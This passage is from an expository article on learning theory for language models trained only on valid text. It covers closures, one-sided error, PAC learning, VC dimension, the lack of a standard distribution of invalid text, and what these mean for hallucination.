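# One-sided error and hallucination in language models that learn only from valid text

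## Valid strings, training examples and two kinds of mistake

A language model is a computer program that produces text, and it learns to do so mainly from text that people wrote. That text provides examples of acceptable writing but no matching supply of unacceptable writing, and there is no standard distribution of invalid text to draw from. Learning theory, the mathematical study of what a learner can infer from examples, has dealt with this situation since the 1960s. Theorists sometimes require such a learner to have one-sided error, meaning that it may leave out some of what is valid but must never include anything invalid. A language model that met this requirement would never produce false or malformed text, so the requirement bears on hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce plausible falsehoods.

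### Strings, languages and candidates

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, such as the characters on a keyboard. A string is a finite sequence of those symbols. "Cat", "xq7", the full text of a novel and the empty string, which has no symbols, are all strings. The universe is the set of all strings. It is infinite, but one can list its members in order, shortest first.

A language, in the formal sense, is any set of strings. The target language, written K, is the unknown set of all valid strings, and every other string in the universe is invalid. What "valid" means depends on the application. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024), on which most later work builds, suggests thinking of K as the set of grammatical sentences. In *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024), K stands for the facts of the world. *PAC Learning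 to Sample* (Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis, 2026) gives a more concrete example, in which K is the set of valid Python programs and the invalid strings are programs that do not compile.

The learner is given a candidate collection, a possibly infinite list of languages that includes K, but is not told which one is K. Some restriction of this kind is necessary. If K could be any set of strings, then for each string that had not yet appeared in the training text, one possible K would contain it and another would not, and no amount of training text would help decide between them.

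Since only membership matters here, theorists often replace strings with whole numbers, which are easier to reason about. Take the positive integers as the universe, and let the candidates be, in this order:

1. all integers
2. the multiples of 2
3. the multiples of 4
4. the multiples of 5

K is one of these four, and the learner has to work out which strings it can safely produce. All four are infinite. Kleinberg and Mullainathan require this so that a generator never runs out of new strings.

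### What a sample of valid strings settles

A positive example is a string that the learner sees marked as valid, and a negative example is one marked as invalid. Suppose the learner receives 4, 8 and 20 as positive examples. This rules out the multiples of 5, because 4 and 8 are not among them. Each of the other three candidates contains all three examples. A candidate that contains every positive example seen so far is called a consistent hypothesis.

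The closure of the sample is the set of strings that belong to every consistent hypothesis. In the example, the consistent hypotheses are the integers, the multiples of 2 and the multiples of 4, so the closure is the multiples of 4. The learner has never seen 12, but 12 is in the closure and is therefore certain to be valid, because K is itself a consistent hypothesis and any string in all of them is in K. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, add that the closure is the largest set with this guarantee. A string outside it, such as 6, is missing from at least one consistent hypothesis, and that hypothesis may be K, so outputting 6 risks an error.

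Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare the closure to a convex hull, the shape a rubber band makes when stretched around a set of pins. A few points from an unknown convex region of the plane are not enough to reconstruct the region, but all of the infinitely many points inside their convex hull must lie in it.

The closure can grow as examples come in. After the number 20 alone, all four candidates are consistent and the closure is only the multiples of 20. The number 8 eliminates the multiples of 5, and the closure widens to the multiples of 4. If 6 came next, the closure would widen to all even numbers. No positive example can eliminate a candidate that is too large, so "all integers" always stays consistent, whatever K is. A negative example can eliminate such candidates. If the learner instead found out after 20 and 8 that 6 is invalid, it could rule out both "all integers" and "multiples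 of 2", and would know that K is the multiples of 4.

*On the Limits of Language Generation*, by Kalavasis and colleagues, also uses "consistent" to describe a generator whose outputs are all valid and new. "Valid generation" is a clearer name for avoiding invalid output, and using it reserves "consistent" for candidates.

### False positives and false negatives

A learner that guesses at K can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is an invalid string that the guess includes. A false negative is a valid string that the guess leaves out. If K is the multiples of 4 and the learner guesses the even numbers, then 2, 6 and 10 are false positives. If K is the even numbers and the learner guesses the multiples of 4, the same three numbers are false negatives.

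Consider a cautious learner that has seen 4, 8 and 20 and always guesses the closure. Three possibilities for K remain.

| If K is | Is 12 valid? | Is 6 valid? | What the closure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| all integers | yes | yes | three quarters of K |
| the multiples of 2 | yes | yes | half of K |
| the multiples of 4 | yes | no | nothing |

The cautious learner makes no false positives in any row, but it does make false negatives. If K is the even numbers, it misses 2, 6, 10 and every second even number after that. A generator's breadth is the share of K that it can produce, and for many richer collections full breadth conflicts with validity.

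### Generators as probability distributions

A language model produces one string at a time, chosen partly at random, rather than a set of strings. The usual definition, as in *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026), is that a language model is a probability distribution over all strings, so each string has a probability of zero or more and the probabilities add up to 1. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023), a set of course notes, gives an example with a one-letter alphabet, in which the empty string has probability 1/2, "a" has 1/4, "aa" has 1/8, and so on. Flipping a coin before each letter to decide whether to stop or write another "a" produces the same distribution. Real models also usually generate strings one symbol at a time, with a probability for each possible next symbol and one for stopping.

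Suppose a generator of integers uses the same halving, producing 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's error rate as the total probability it puts on invalid strings. If K is all integers, this generator's error rate is zero. If K is the even numbers, the rate is 2/3, and if K is the multiples of 4, it is 14/15. The generator is the same in all three cases, so its probabilities alone do not determine its error rate.

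In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis and colleagues use a stricter test based on the generator's support, the set of strings to which it gives nonzero probability. The generator fails if its support contains any invalid string or any training example. For example, let K be the multiples of 4, and suppose a generator outputs only new multiples of 4, except for a 6 once in a billion tries. Its error rate is negligible, but it fails the support test. A theorem about one measure may therefore imply little about the other.

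### What the model simplifies

The theory treats every string as either valid or invalid, so a biography with one wrong date is as invalid as one that is entirely invented. Kalai and colleagues accept this for simplicity and grant that degrees of error would be more natural for long answers. They also note that whether an answer is wrong can depend on what the user meant but didn't write. For example, a user might ask about phones, meaning landlines, and the model might describe cellphones.

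The basic model also assumes that every training example is valid, although actual training text contains mistakes and half-truths. Kalai and colleagues keep the assumption because they want to show that errors arise even when it holds, and they expect more errors when it does not.

A prompt and its response can be treated as a single string, so they don't need a separate theory. Kleinberg and Mullainathan join the two end to end and ask whether the result belongs to K. Kalai and colleagues use pairs of prompt and response, which is nearly equivalent. The two parts have to stay together because the same response can be valid after one prompt and wrong after another. In Kalai and colleagues' example, "her mind" correctly completes "She lost it and was completely out of", but is an error if "She" is changed to "He". They also count abstention as valid. For a question about someone's birthday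 in a year of 365 days, there are 364 invalid dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know".

### Two meanings of "hallucination"

In ordinary use, a hallucination is a plausible falsehood. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Usage varies at the edges. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas would not apply the everyday word to errors copied from training data or to slips of arithmetic. Kalai and colleagues do apply it to a miscount: when they asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", the same model answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. (There is one.)

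In the theory, a hallucination is any output outside K. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026), for example, uses the word for incorrect strings in general. This is broader than the everyday sense because a program that fails to compile counts as a hallucination when K is the set of valid programs, though it would mislead nobody. It can also be narrower, because "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is not a hallucination when K is the set of grammatical sentences. A theorem that rules out hallucinations therefore rules out falsehoods only if K is the set of true statements and that set is on the learner's list of candidates. Writing a list that includes K is easy when K is the multiples of 4, but assuming that the list includes the set of truths about the world is a large assumption.

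### PAC learning and VC dimension

In the standard theory of learning from examples, called PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, the learner sees invalid strings as well as valid ones. It receives strings drawn at random from a fixed distribution, each labelled valid or invalid, and produces a guess at which strings are valid. The guess may contain both false positives and false negatives. The learner succeeds if its guess mislabels a fresh string from the same distribution with probability at most ε, and it must succeed with probability at least 1 − δ.

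*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) explains the two allowances with the example of a person who tastes some papayas and wants to predict from colour and softness which others will be tasty. Every papaya in the sample may happen to taste bad, and δ covers that chance. Even a representative sample misses fine detail, so ε allows for some error in the predictions.

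They prove that for a finite collection of N candidates, ln(N/δ)/ε labelled examples are enough. With the four candidates above, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that makes 44. A candidate that mislabels more than a tenth of strings has at most a 0.9 chance of agreeing with any one example, so it has less than a 1 percent chance of agreeing with all 44. At most three of the four candidates can be that bad, so the chance that any of them fits all 44 examples is under 3 percent. The learner can therefore pick any candidate that fits all the labels. Kalavasis and colleagues, in *PAC Learning to Sample*, contrast this kind of guarantee, where the number of examples is known in advance, with the older tradition of learning "in the limit", where the learner must eventually stop making mistakes but no one can say beforehand when.

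The formula doesn't work for an infinite collection, so we need a different measure of size. A collection shatters a set of strings if, for every way of labelling them valid or invalid, some candidate matches all the labels. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the collection shatters. The four candidates shatter the set {2, 5}: "all integers" contains both numbers, "multiples of 2" contains only 2, "multiples of 5" contains only 5, and "multiples of 4" contains neither. A set of three numbers has eight labellings, and each candidate matches only one, so four candidates can't shatter it and the VC dimension is 2. A collection is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

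PAC learning needs a distribution that covers invalid strings, both to supply negative examples and to determine how much each false positive counts. Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026) observe in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* that there is no canonical distribution of this kind for the output of language models.

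## Why invalid text has no standard distribution

In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant used elephants to explain why a theory of learning might leave out negative examples. He granted that it may be reasonable to discuss the distribution of elephants' attributes, but added that "we may prefer not discussing the distribution of the attributes of non-elephants" (quoted in Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2025, *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*). Elephants are a population, so a zoologist can measure a few hundred of them and estimate what share have tusks. Non-elephants include mice, teapots and thunderstorms, and the share of them that is grey depends on which ones the zoologist looks at.

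Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, avoided the problem by assuming a distribution over only the examples of the concept and requiring that the learned rule never accept a non-example. He noted that tolerating some wrong acceptances would require a second distribution, over the non-examples. Hanneke and colleagues argue that the elephant remark is even more compelling for generative models, which train on valid text.

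### The argument in four steps

Training text is a sample from a distribution that depends on how often people write each sentence and which web pages and books the collectors choose. The distribution is messy, but it exists independently of the learner, and most of the text it produces is valid. An engineer can therefore estimate a model's false-negative rate by setting aside part of the text and counting how much of it the model wrongly rejects.

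Second, invalid strings vastly outnumber valid ones. There are 27³⁰, or about 9 × 10⁴², strings of 30 characters made from the 26 letters and the space. "Ada was born on tenth December" is one of them, and nearly all the rest are gibberish.

Third, no process samples from all the invalid strings. People write some of them, such as typing errors, lies and programs that don't compile, but each kind has its own source and frequencies. There is no neutral default either, because no uniform distribution exists over infinitely many strings. Someone has to decide how fast probability falls as strings get longer, and which strings of a given length are more probable.

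A false-positive rate is the share of invalid strings that a model wrongly accepts. The rate is undefined until someone chooses how to draw those strings, and different choices can give completely different rates.

### One checker, several false-positive rates

Suppose a program checks whether 30-character strings are valid. It accepts 60% of false birthday sentences and rejects every other invalid string. Suppose, generously, that each of the world's eight billion people has 364 false birthday sentences of this length, for a total of about 3 × 10¹².

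| How the invalid strings are drawn | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| All invalid 30-character strings equally likely | about 2 × 10⁻³¹ |
| Half as above, half false birthdays | 30% |
| False birthdays only, all equally likely | 60% |
| Only false birthdays that the checker accepts | 100% |

The checker is the same in every row. Its developer could truthfully report a rate of practically zero, while a user who asks it about birthdays would see one of 60%.

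Kearns, Li and colleagues make this dependence explicit in *Recent Results on Boolean Concept Learning*. Their learner has two buttons, one that draws a positive example and one that draws a negative example, each from its own distribution. In their example, it must tell lions from other animals. It may need the rule "large, clawed, four-legged mammal" among animals in general, while "has claws" might be enough among circus animals. The accuracy of the short rule therefore depends on which non-lions the second button supplies.

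### Choosing a distribution of errors

The most direct solution is to choose a distribution for invalid text and state it. Kalai and colleagues do this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* when they compare a model against uniformly random errors.

Lee and colleagues show that choosing a reference distribution can make more collections learnable from positive examples. With positive examples alone and no assumption about the distribution, a learner cannot learn even half-planes, the sets of points on one side of a straight line. Lee and colleagues also let the learner draw unlabelled samples from a reference distribution. The learner can use these to estimate how much each candidate covers, which gives it a reason not to guess that everything is valid. They also assume that the true distribution, which covers valid and invalid points, never puts much weight where the reference puts little.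 In the simplest version, the true probability of any set is at most 1/σ times its reference probability, for some known σ between 0 and 1. Every collection with finite VC dimension is then learnable. Ignoring logarithmic factors and the allowance for unlucky samples, the number of examples in their bound is the VC dimension divided by (εσ)².

The choice of negatives now affects the bound through σ. Suppose false birthdays make up one in a million of the reference strings but a tenth of the strings used to judge the model. Then σ can be at most 1/100,000, and the bound is ten billion times larger than with σ = 1. The reference distribution helps in practice only if it already contains a fair share of the errors that matter.

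### Demanding a guarantee against every distribution

A more cautious approach is to require a low false-positive rate under every distribution of invalid strings, rather than choosing one (last row of the table). But if a guess includes even one invalid string, a distribution that puts all its weight on that string makes the rate 100%. Only guesses with no false positives meet this requirement, and a learner that sees only positive examples can be sure of meeting it only if its guess stays within the closure.

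The learner that Kearns and colleagues describe for the lion problem starts with an impossible rule that requires every attribute and also the absence of every attribute. Each time it sees a lion, it deletes the requirements that the lion fails to meet. It never deletes a requirement of the true rule, since every lion meets those. Its rule is therefore always at least as strict as the true one and never accepts a non-lion, in a circus or anywhere else. But it can reject unusual lions. If the sample contains no unusually small lions, the requirement "large" remains, and the rule rejects them.

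A proof in *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, 2026) shows how an opponent can exploit a less cautious learner. In a simplified form of its example, the true language K consists of a large known set A plus exactly one extra string from a list b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on. All the training examples come from A, and the learner must name one of the candidate languages. If it always answers "A plus b₇", the opponent makes K equal to A plus b₈ and puts a large share of the probability on b₇, which is then invalid.

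A learner can lower its expected false-positive rate by choosing at random. If it adds one of a hundred extra strings to its guess, each with equal chance, it includes any particular invalid string only 1% of the time, so its expected false-positive rate is at most 1% under every distribution fixed in advance. But at least 99 of the 100 possible guesses still contain an invalid string. A guarantee against every distribution therefore pushes a learner towards having no false positives, but does not strictly require this if it covers only the average over the learner's random choices.

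### Using the generator's own errors

For a generator, a third option is Kalai and colleagues' error rate, or hallucination rate, which weights each invalid string by the generator's own probability of producing it. This rate needs no outside distribution, and it measures how often the output is wrong, which is what users care about. A person or program must still judge which outputs are invalid.

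But the weights apply only to one generator at one point in training. Early in training, 8% of a generator's output might be gibberish and 2% false birthdays, for an error rate of 10%. Later, gibberish might fall to 0.1% and false birthdays rise to 3%, for an error rate of 3.1%. The checker from the table would wrongly accept 12% of the invalid outputs early in training, when only a fifth of them are false birthdays, and 58% later, when nearly all of them are. The same checker would then miss most of the errors, even though the generator makes fewer of them.

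The errors of language models have also changed as the models developed. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, note that n-gram models, which choose each word from counts of short word sequences, often produced obvious nonsense, whereas the errors of modern models are fluent and harder to detect. Errors collected from an old model are therefore a poor sample of a new model's errors.

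### What likelihood training does to unseen text

One objection is that language models already learn from implicit negative examples. Maximum likelihood pretraining adjusts a model to make the training text as probable as possible. Since the probabilities of all strings add up to 1, raising the probability of the training text lowers the total probability of all other strings, so each of those strings is in effect a negative example.

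The training text leaves out valid strings as well as invalid ones, so a string's absence doesn't show that it is invalid. Suppose the strings are the integers from 1 to 20 and the training examples are 4, 8 and 20. A model that can set each probability freely fits these examples best by giving each of them 1/3 and every other integer zero. With the candidates used earlier, 12 is in the closure and certainly valid, but it gets the same zero probability as 7, which may well be invalid.

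Real models have far fewer adjustable numbers than there are strings, so they can't set each string's probability separately, and making one sentence more probable also makes similar ones more probable. A simplified example is a model that must spread its probability evenly over one candidate. If that candidate is all 20 integers, the three examples together have probability (1/20)³, or 1 in 8,000. With the ten even numbers this rises to 1 in 1,000, and with the five multiples of 4 to 1 in 125. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the smallest candidate consistent with the examples, so normalisation here partly substitutes for negative examples.

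A model that sees only members of a set K can treat what it hasn't seen as excluded because it assumes that all members of K appear equally often. Suppose instead that K is the even numbers but people write multiples of 4 in 999 cases out of 1,000. Three examples will all be multiples of 4 with probability 99.7%, and the model will treat 6 as excluded when it is only rare. Written language is at least this uneven. Most valid sentences longer than a few words have never been written, so a sentence's absence from the training text is weak evidence that it is invalid.

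LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, tested how accurately language models estimate the probability of text. Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so they trained one model on 1.5 million web sentences and treated its output as an artificial language, whose probabilities they could calculate exactly. They then trained new models on a million sequences from this language. One of these, GPT2-medium, assigned almost exactly the right probabilities to the training sequences after about five passes through them. On sequences from the same language that were not in the training data, the new models' probabilities stayed too low, and the shortfall was larger for rarer sequences. Training on 30 million sequences reduced the error but did not remove it.

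LeBrun and colleagues looked for the missing probability by corrupting the test sequences with up to 30 random edits each, swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing words and word fragments. In this experiment, likelihood training produced a model that gave too little probability to unseen sequences of the language and too much to heavily corrupted ones. They acknowledge that an edit can occasionally produce another well-formed sentence, though they expect this to be rare. The model that defines their artificial language also gives every sequence some probability, so the corrupted sequences are improbable in that language rather than strictly outside it.

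If K is infinite and a model gives some invalid string a probability above zero, the model cannot rank every valid string above every invalid one. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) shows this when K is the set of grammatical sentences. Suppose a model gives some ungrammatical string a probability of one in a billion. At most a billion strings can be at least that probable, because the probabilities of all strings sum to 1. There are infinitely many grammatical sentences, so all but at most a billion of them rank below the ungrammatical string. The same argument applies to any other infinite K.

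The overlap also appears among ordinary short sentences. Hu and colleagues explain it with a model in which a string's probability depends on both what the writer wants to convey and whether the writer makes a mistake in expressing it. An unusual message in perfect grammar can therefore be less probable than a common message with an error. For instance, GPT-2 assigns a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to "The moon emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons.

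They tested GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B on five English collections of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They measured how often a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one, where guessing would give 50%. The result never exceeded 75%. When they compared only matched pairs, such as the same sentence with and without an agreement error, the models gave the grammatical version a higher score about 80% of the time. The models had therefore learned a good deal of grammar, but a cut-off on probability would not reliably separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Matched pairs would not help a learner that has only valid text, since someone has to write the ungrammatical half.

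### Artificial negative examples

Engineers can make invalid text when they have none. The simplest method is to damage real text, as LeBrun and colleagues did with random edits, but the editing procedure then determines what the invalid examples look like. Random edits mostly produce broken sentences close to real ones, so a model trained to reject them gets little training on fluent falsehoods. A more targeted edit can produce such falsehoods, for example by replacing the date in a true sentence about someone's birthday with any other date. But this works only for people whose birthdays the text already gives, because it needs a true sentence to edit.

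Noise-contrastive estimation is a more systematic method. An engineer chooses a noise distribution, for example one that picks each word independently in proportion to its frequency, and trains a model to tell real text from noise. With equal amounts of each, the ideal classifier's probability that a string is real equals the string's probability under the data divided by the sum of its probabilities under the data and the noise. Suppose a valid but rare sentence has probability 10⁻¹² in the data and 10⁻¹⁰ in the noise. The ideal classifier gives it a 1% chance of being real. This is correct as an estimate of the sentence's source, because 99 out of 100 copies come from the noise, but it doesn't measure whether the sentence is valid.

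Hu and colleagues also tried closely related scores, which divide a sentence's probability under the language model by its probability under random noise, with words drawn either uniformly or by frequency. These ratios did not separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences well either, and did not exceed the same 75% ceiling.

Other methods use a second neural network to make the negatives harder. In ELECTRA, a pretraining method from 2020, a small language model replaces some words with plausible alternatives, and the main model learns to spot the replacements. "The chef cooked the meal" might become "the chef ate the meal". The main model should mark "ate" as a replacement, even though the new sentence is valid. The negatives are therefore the small model's guesses, both good and bad.

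A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other: a generator, which produces samples, and a discriminator, which tries to tell them from real data. The negatives are whatever the generator currently produces, so their distribution changes throughout training. If the generator ever matched the real data perfectly, its samples would be as good as real examples, and the discriminator could only guess. Telling them apart would mean rejecting valid strings only because the generator produced them.

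All these methods can teach a model useful things about language. But the error rate on the artificial negatives depends on the editing rule, noise source or rival network that made them, so it applies to other invalid strings only as far as they resemble those negatives.

### Errors that text labels as errors

A last objection is that ordinary text does contain labelled negative examples. Newspapers print corrections, encyclopaedias list common misconceptions, and programmers post code that fails and ask why. Linguists put an asterisk before ungrammatical sentences, as in Noam Chomsky's "*Furiously sleep ideas green colorless".

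In principle this can supply the negative information that positive examples otherwise lack. Suppose the strings include notes such as "not 6", and every candidate contains "not 6" exactly when it does not contain 6. A learner that has seen the positive examples 4, 8, 20 and "not 6" can then rule out "all integers" and "multiples of 2", just as if someone had given it 6 as a negative example.

The learner can use the note only because the list of candidates ties each note to its number. A language model has to learn from text alone what "erratum", "myth" and an asterisk mean, and whether the person who used them is reliable. Large models clearly do learn much of this. But the labelled errors are again a selection, because people write about mistakes that are common, harmful or amusing enough to correct. A model's own fluent inventions may be none of these.

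Background knowledge can also help a learner identify invalid statements that nobody has labeled. From a person's true birthday and the fact that people have only one, a learner can infer that the other 364 dates are wrong. If the person's birthday never appears in the text, the learner can still infer that 364 of the 365 dates are wrong, but not which ones.

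## One-sided error: omissions allowed, false inclusions forbidden

If a guarantee rules out false positives altogether, the remaining error is how much the learner leaves out, and measuring that requires only a distribution over valid strings.

### The definition

Let D be a distribution over K, such as the one that produces the training text. The learner draws examples from D and outputs a set of strings h. With probability at least 1 − δ, h must meet two conditions:

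- h ⊆ K, meaning that h contains no invalid string.
- D(K \ h) ≤ ε, meaning that a fresh string from D falls outside h with probability at most ε.

A collection is learnable in this sense if some learner meets both conditions for every K in the collection and every D over K, using a number of examples that depends only on ε and δ. Either condition alone is trivial to meet, since the empty set contains no invalid strings and the set of all strings omits nothing. Omissions are weighted by how often D produces the omitted strings, so leaving out a sentence that people write once in a century adds almost nothing to the error, whereas including even one invalid string, however obscure, breaks the guarantee.

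Valiant's 1984 paper gives this guarantee and calls it "one-sided error learning". His learner received random positive examples and could also ask an oracle whether a given string was valid, which is called a membership query. Valiant ruled out false positives because the particular collections in his paper were learnable without them, and he expected that other cases might call for errors on both sides. The PAC model in today's textbooks, which uses both positive and negative examples and allows both kinds of error, later replaced his. Hanneke and colleagues point out that people widely credit Valiant's paper with introducing PAC learning, although it defined a different model.

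Valiant also used a counting argument to show how omissions shrink as examples arrive. The cautious lion learner makes no queries. It starts with every possible requirement and deletes those that some lion fails to meet. With 20 yes-or-no attributes there are 40 requirements ("large", "not large", and so on), and the learner deletes exactly 20 of them after seeing the first lion. Each later lion that the rule wrongly rejects leads to at least one more deletion, so the rule can wrongly reject at most 20 lions during learning. As long as the rule still rejects at least 1% of lions, each new lion has at least a 1% chance of causing a deletion. Valiant's bound then implies that, with probability at least 99%, the rule will reject fewer than 1% of lions after the learner has seen about 4,900 more.

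### Why no safe learner beats the closure

Without queries, a learner has only its sample. Any string outside the closure is missing from at least one consistent hypothesis, and the learner could have received the same sample if that hypothesis were the target. To guarantee no false positives, the learner must therefore include only strings in the closure.

The closure is always safe, and any smaller set leaves out at least as much of K. Replacing any safe learner's output with the closure therefore keeps the learner safe and never adds omissions. The remaining question is whether the closure of a reasonably sized sample covers nearly all of D.

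The learner can overfit. A single set that is fixed before seeing the examples and misses 10% of D has only a 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, chance of containing all of 50 examples. But the learner builds the closure around the examples, so the closure always contains all of them, even if it contains almost nothing else. The examples are good evidence about the closure only if the collection doesn't have too many different sets to choose from.

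Every closure is an intersection of candidates, so the relevant measure is the VC dimension d of the family of intersections, not of the original collection. If d is finite, about (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. If d is infinite, no single number of examples is enough for every target and distribution. Balas Natarajan established this characterisation in 1987 for learners that must output a member of the collection, Haim Shvaytser extended it in 1990 to learners that may output any set, and Kivinen (1995), in *Learning Reliably and with One-Sided Error*, sharpened the bounds on the number of examples.

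The condition changes slightly for strings of exactly d bits, which form the Boolean cube. There are only 2ᵈ such strings, so every VC dimension is finite and a learner could in principle wait to see them all, but for 100 bits that would take more than 10³⁰ examples. Theorists therefore require that the number of examples grow no faster than a fixed power of d. This is possible exactly when the VC dimension of the intersections also grows no faster than a fixed power of d.

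A 2024 theorem by Steve Hanneke makes the condition easier to check. The VC dimension of the family of intersections is the largest k for which some k points all lie in one candidate and, for each of those points, another candidate contains the other k − 1 but leaves that one out. Given k such points, intersecting the right candidates removes any selection of them, so the intersections shatter all k. Conversely, if the intersections shatter k points, then for each point some intersection leaves out only that point, and at least one of the candidates forming that intersection must do the same.

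### A success and two failures

**Axis-parallel rectangles.** Suppose papayas are tasty exactly when their colour lies in one range and their softness in another. On a chart of colour against softness, K is a rectangle with horizontal and vertical sides, and the closure of a sample of tasty papayas is the smallest such rectangle containing them.

No five points pass the test above, because any rectangle that contains the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest of them also contains the fifth. Four points in a diamond pass it, so the intersections have VC dimension 4 and the collection is learnable.

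We can also work out the number of examples directly. For ε = 0.1, suppose a strip along the inside of each side of K contains 2.5% of the probability, assuming D is spread out rather than concentrated on a few points or lines. If the sample has a point in each of the four strips, the closure misses only parts of the strips, which together contain at most 10% of the probability. The chance that 176 examples all miss a particular strip is 0.975¹⁷⁶, or about 1.2%, so the chance that they miss any of the four is under 5%.

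This success depends on requiring certainty on only one side. Ronald Rivest and Robert Sloan proposed a stricter model, "reliable and probably useful" learning, in which the learner sees labelled valid and invalid examples and may answer "don't know", but must never be wrong when it answers "valid" or "invalid". Kivinen (1992), in *Problems in Computational Learning Theory*, proved that no finite sample is enough to learn rectangles in this model. For example, let K be a small square in the bottom left corner of the chart, and let the invalid points lie on a line that slopes down from top left to bottom right. For any point on the line, some rectangle contains K and that point but no other point on the line. The learner can therefore never conclude from the invalid points it has seen that an unseen one is invalid. If half the probability is spread along the line, the learner has to answer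 "don't know" about half the time, however many examples it has.

**Half-planes.** K is everything on one side of an unknown straight line, and the closure of a sample is its convex hull. A straight line can separate any one point on a circle from any finite number of others, so the test succeeds for every k and the collection is not learnable. Suppose D is uniform on a circle inside K. The convex hull of any finite sample touches the circle only at the sampled points, so a fresh example falls outside the hull with probability 1.

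How much the hull misses depends heavily on D. If D were uniform over the disc inside the circle, the hull of a thousand examples would miss only about 3% of the disc. Half-planes fail because the definition requires the learner to succeed for every D, including distributions concentrated entirely on a curve.

Suppose the universe has a million points, and the candidates are the whole universe and every set that omits exactly one point. This collection has VC dimension 1, because no candidate omits two points.

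This class is very easy to learn from labelled examples. The learner guesses that every point is valid except any it has seen marked invalid. The guess can be wrong about only one point. If that point accounts for more than 10% of the distribution, 30 examples will include it with probability over 95%.

When the learner sees only valid examples, any unseen point may be the missing one, so the closure is just the sample. After 1,000 examples, the learner can safely include at most 1,000 points, about 0.1% of a uniform target. Covering 90% of the target would take about 2.3 million examples, which is more than the number of points in the universe. If the universe is infinite, no finite sample is enough.

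The allowance δ lets the learner guess at some unseen points, but far too few to reach the required coverage of 1 − ε. With δ = 0.05, it could add a random 5% of the unseen points to its output. Whichever point is missing, the output would contain it with probability at most the permitted 5%. Coverage would rise only to about 5.1%.

### Two-sided error with valid examples only

A related model also restricts the learner to positive examples but allows false positives. D is now a distribution over all strings, valid and invalid. The learner still receives only the valid ones, but its error is the total probability, under D, of the strings on which h and K disagree. A false positive that D almost never produces therefore adds little to the error.

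For learners that may output any set, this weaker requirement does not make more collections learnable. The condition is still that the intersections have finite VC dimension. Mihály Gereb-Graus characterised this case in 1989.

Lee and colleagues' proof is easiest to picture with half-planes. Suppose all the valid examples come from inside a triangle, and the target may be any of three half-planes, each containing the triangle and bounded by the line through one of its sides. For each target, an opponent can put half of D on the triangle and the other half on points beyond that line. The valid examples have the same distribution in all three cases, so a successful learner must mostly avoid the regions beyond all three sides, and its output must be close to the triangle. By the same reasoning, a learner for half-planes would have to learn polygons with any number of sides. But polygons with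 more sides take more examples to learn, even when the learner sees both valid and invalid examples with labels. No fixed number of examples is therefore enough for half-planes.

The task is difficult because the learner has to do well on every possible D without knowing where the invalid strings are. The argument does not depend on valid strings being rare, since half of D always falls on them.

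### Learners that must name a candidate

A proper learner must output a member of the candidate collection. This restriction makes sense when users need the output to have a particular form, such as a half-plane or a grammar of a certain type. It doesn't change which collections are learnable in PAC learning, but it does when the learner sees only positive examples, because the closure may not be in the collection.

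Natarajan showed that proper learners with one-sided error succeed exactly when the collection has finite VC dimension and the closure of every sample is itself a candidate, as with rectangles. He conjectured that the same condition would apply to learners allowed two-sided error. Ben-David and colleagues refuted this in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* with a collection whose candidates are {1}, {2}, and {1, 2, i} for every whole number i ≥ 3.

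Suppose the sample contains both 1s and 2s but nothing else. The closure is {1, 2}, which is not a candidate, so a proper learner has to add a third number. If it picks that number at random from a thousand possibilities, the expected probability of its false positives under D is at most 0.1%, so the chance that they make up more than 10% of D is at most 1%. If the sample contains a number i of 3 or more, the learner outputs {1, 2, i}. If the sample contains only 1s or only 2s, it outputs {1} or {2} respectively. With enough examples, anything missing from the sample is probably rare. The learner therefore succeeds on a collection for which Natarajan's condition fails.

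Ben-David and colleagues generalise this strategy into a condition called uniform exterior separability. For every small fraction η, there must be a single number M such that, given any sample, the learner can find M consistent hypotheses, repeats allowed, with no string outside the closure appearing in more than a fraction η of them. If the learner then picks one of these hypotheses at random, it contains any particular invalid string with probability at most η. They prove that a collection is properly learnable from positive examples exactly when it satisfies this condition and has finite VC dimension.

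To show that the condition is necessary, the proof starts with any finite sample S and any string x outside its closure. Some hypothesis consistent with S excludes x. An opponent can make that hypothesis the target and choose D to put half its probability on x and spread the other half evenly over S. The learner's error is then at least a half whenever its output includes x, so a successful learner must rarely include x. But its examples all come from S, so it cannot tell which x the opponent chose. It must therefore rarely include any particular string outside the closure, so its random outputs are spread out in the way the condition describes. The proof then uses the finite VC dimension to replace these outputs with a list of bounded length.

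The million-point collection fails the condition badly. Every consistent hypothesis leaves out at most one of the unseen points. Any 100 of these hypotheses together therefore leave out at most 100 unseen points, and every other unseen point appears in all 100 hypotheses.

### Randomness and the axioms of mathematics

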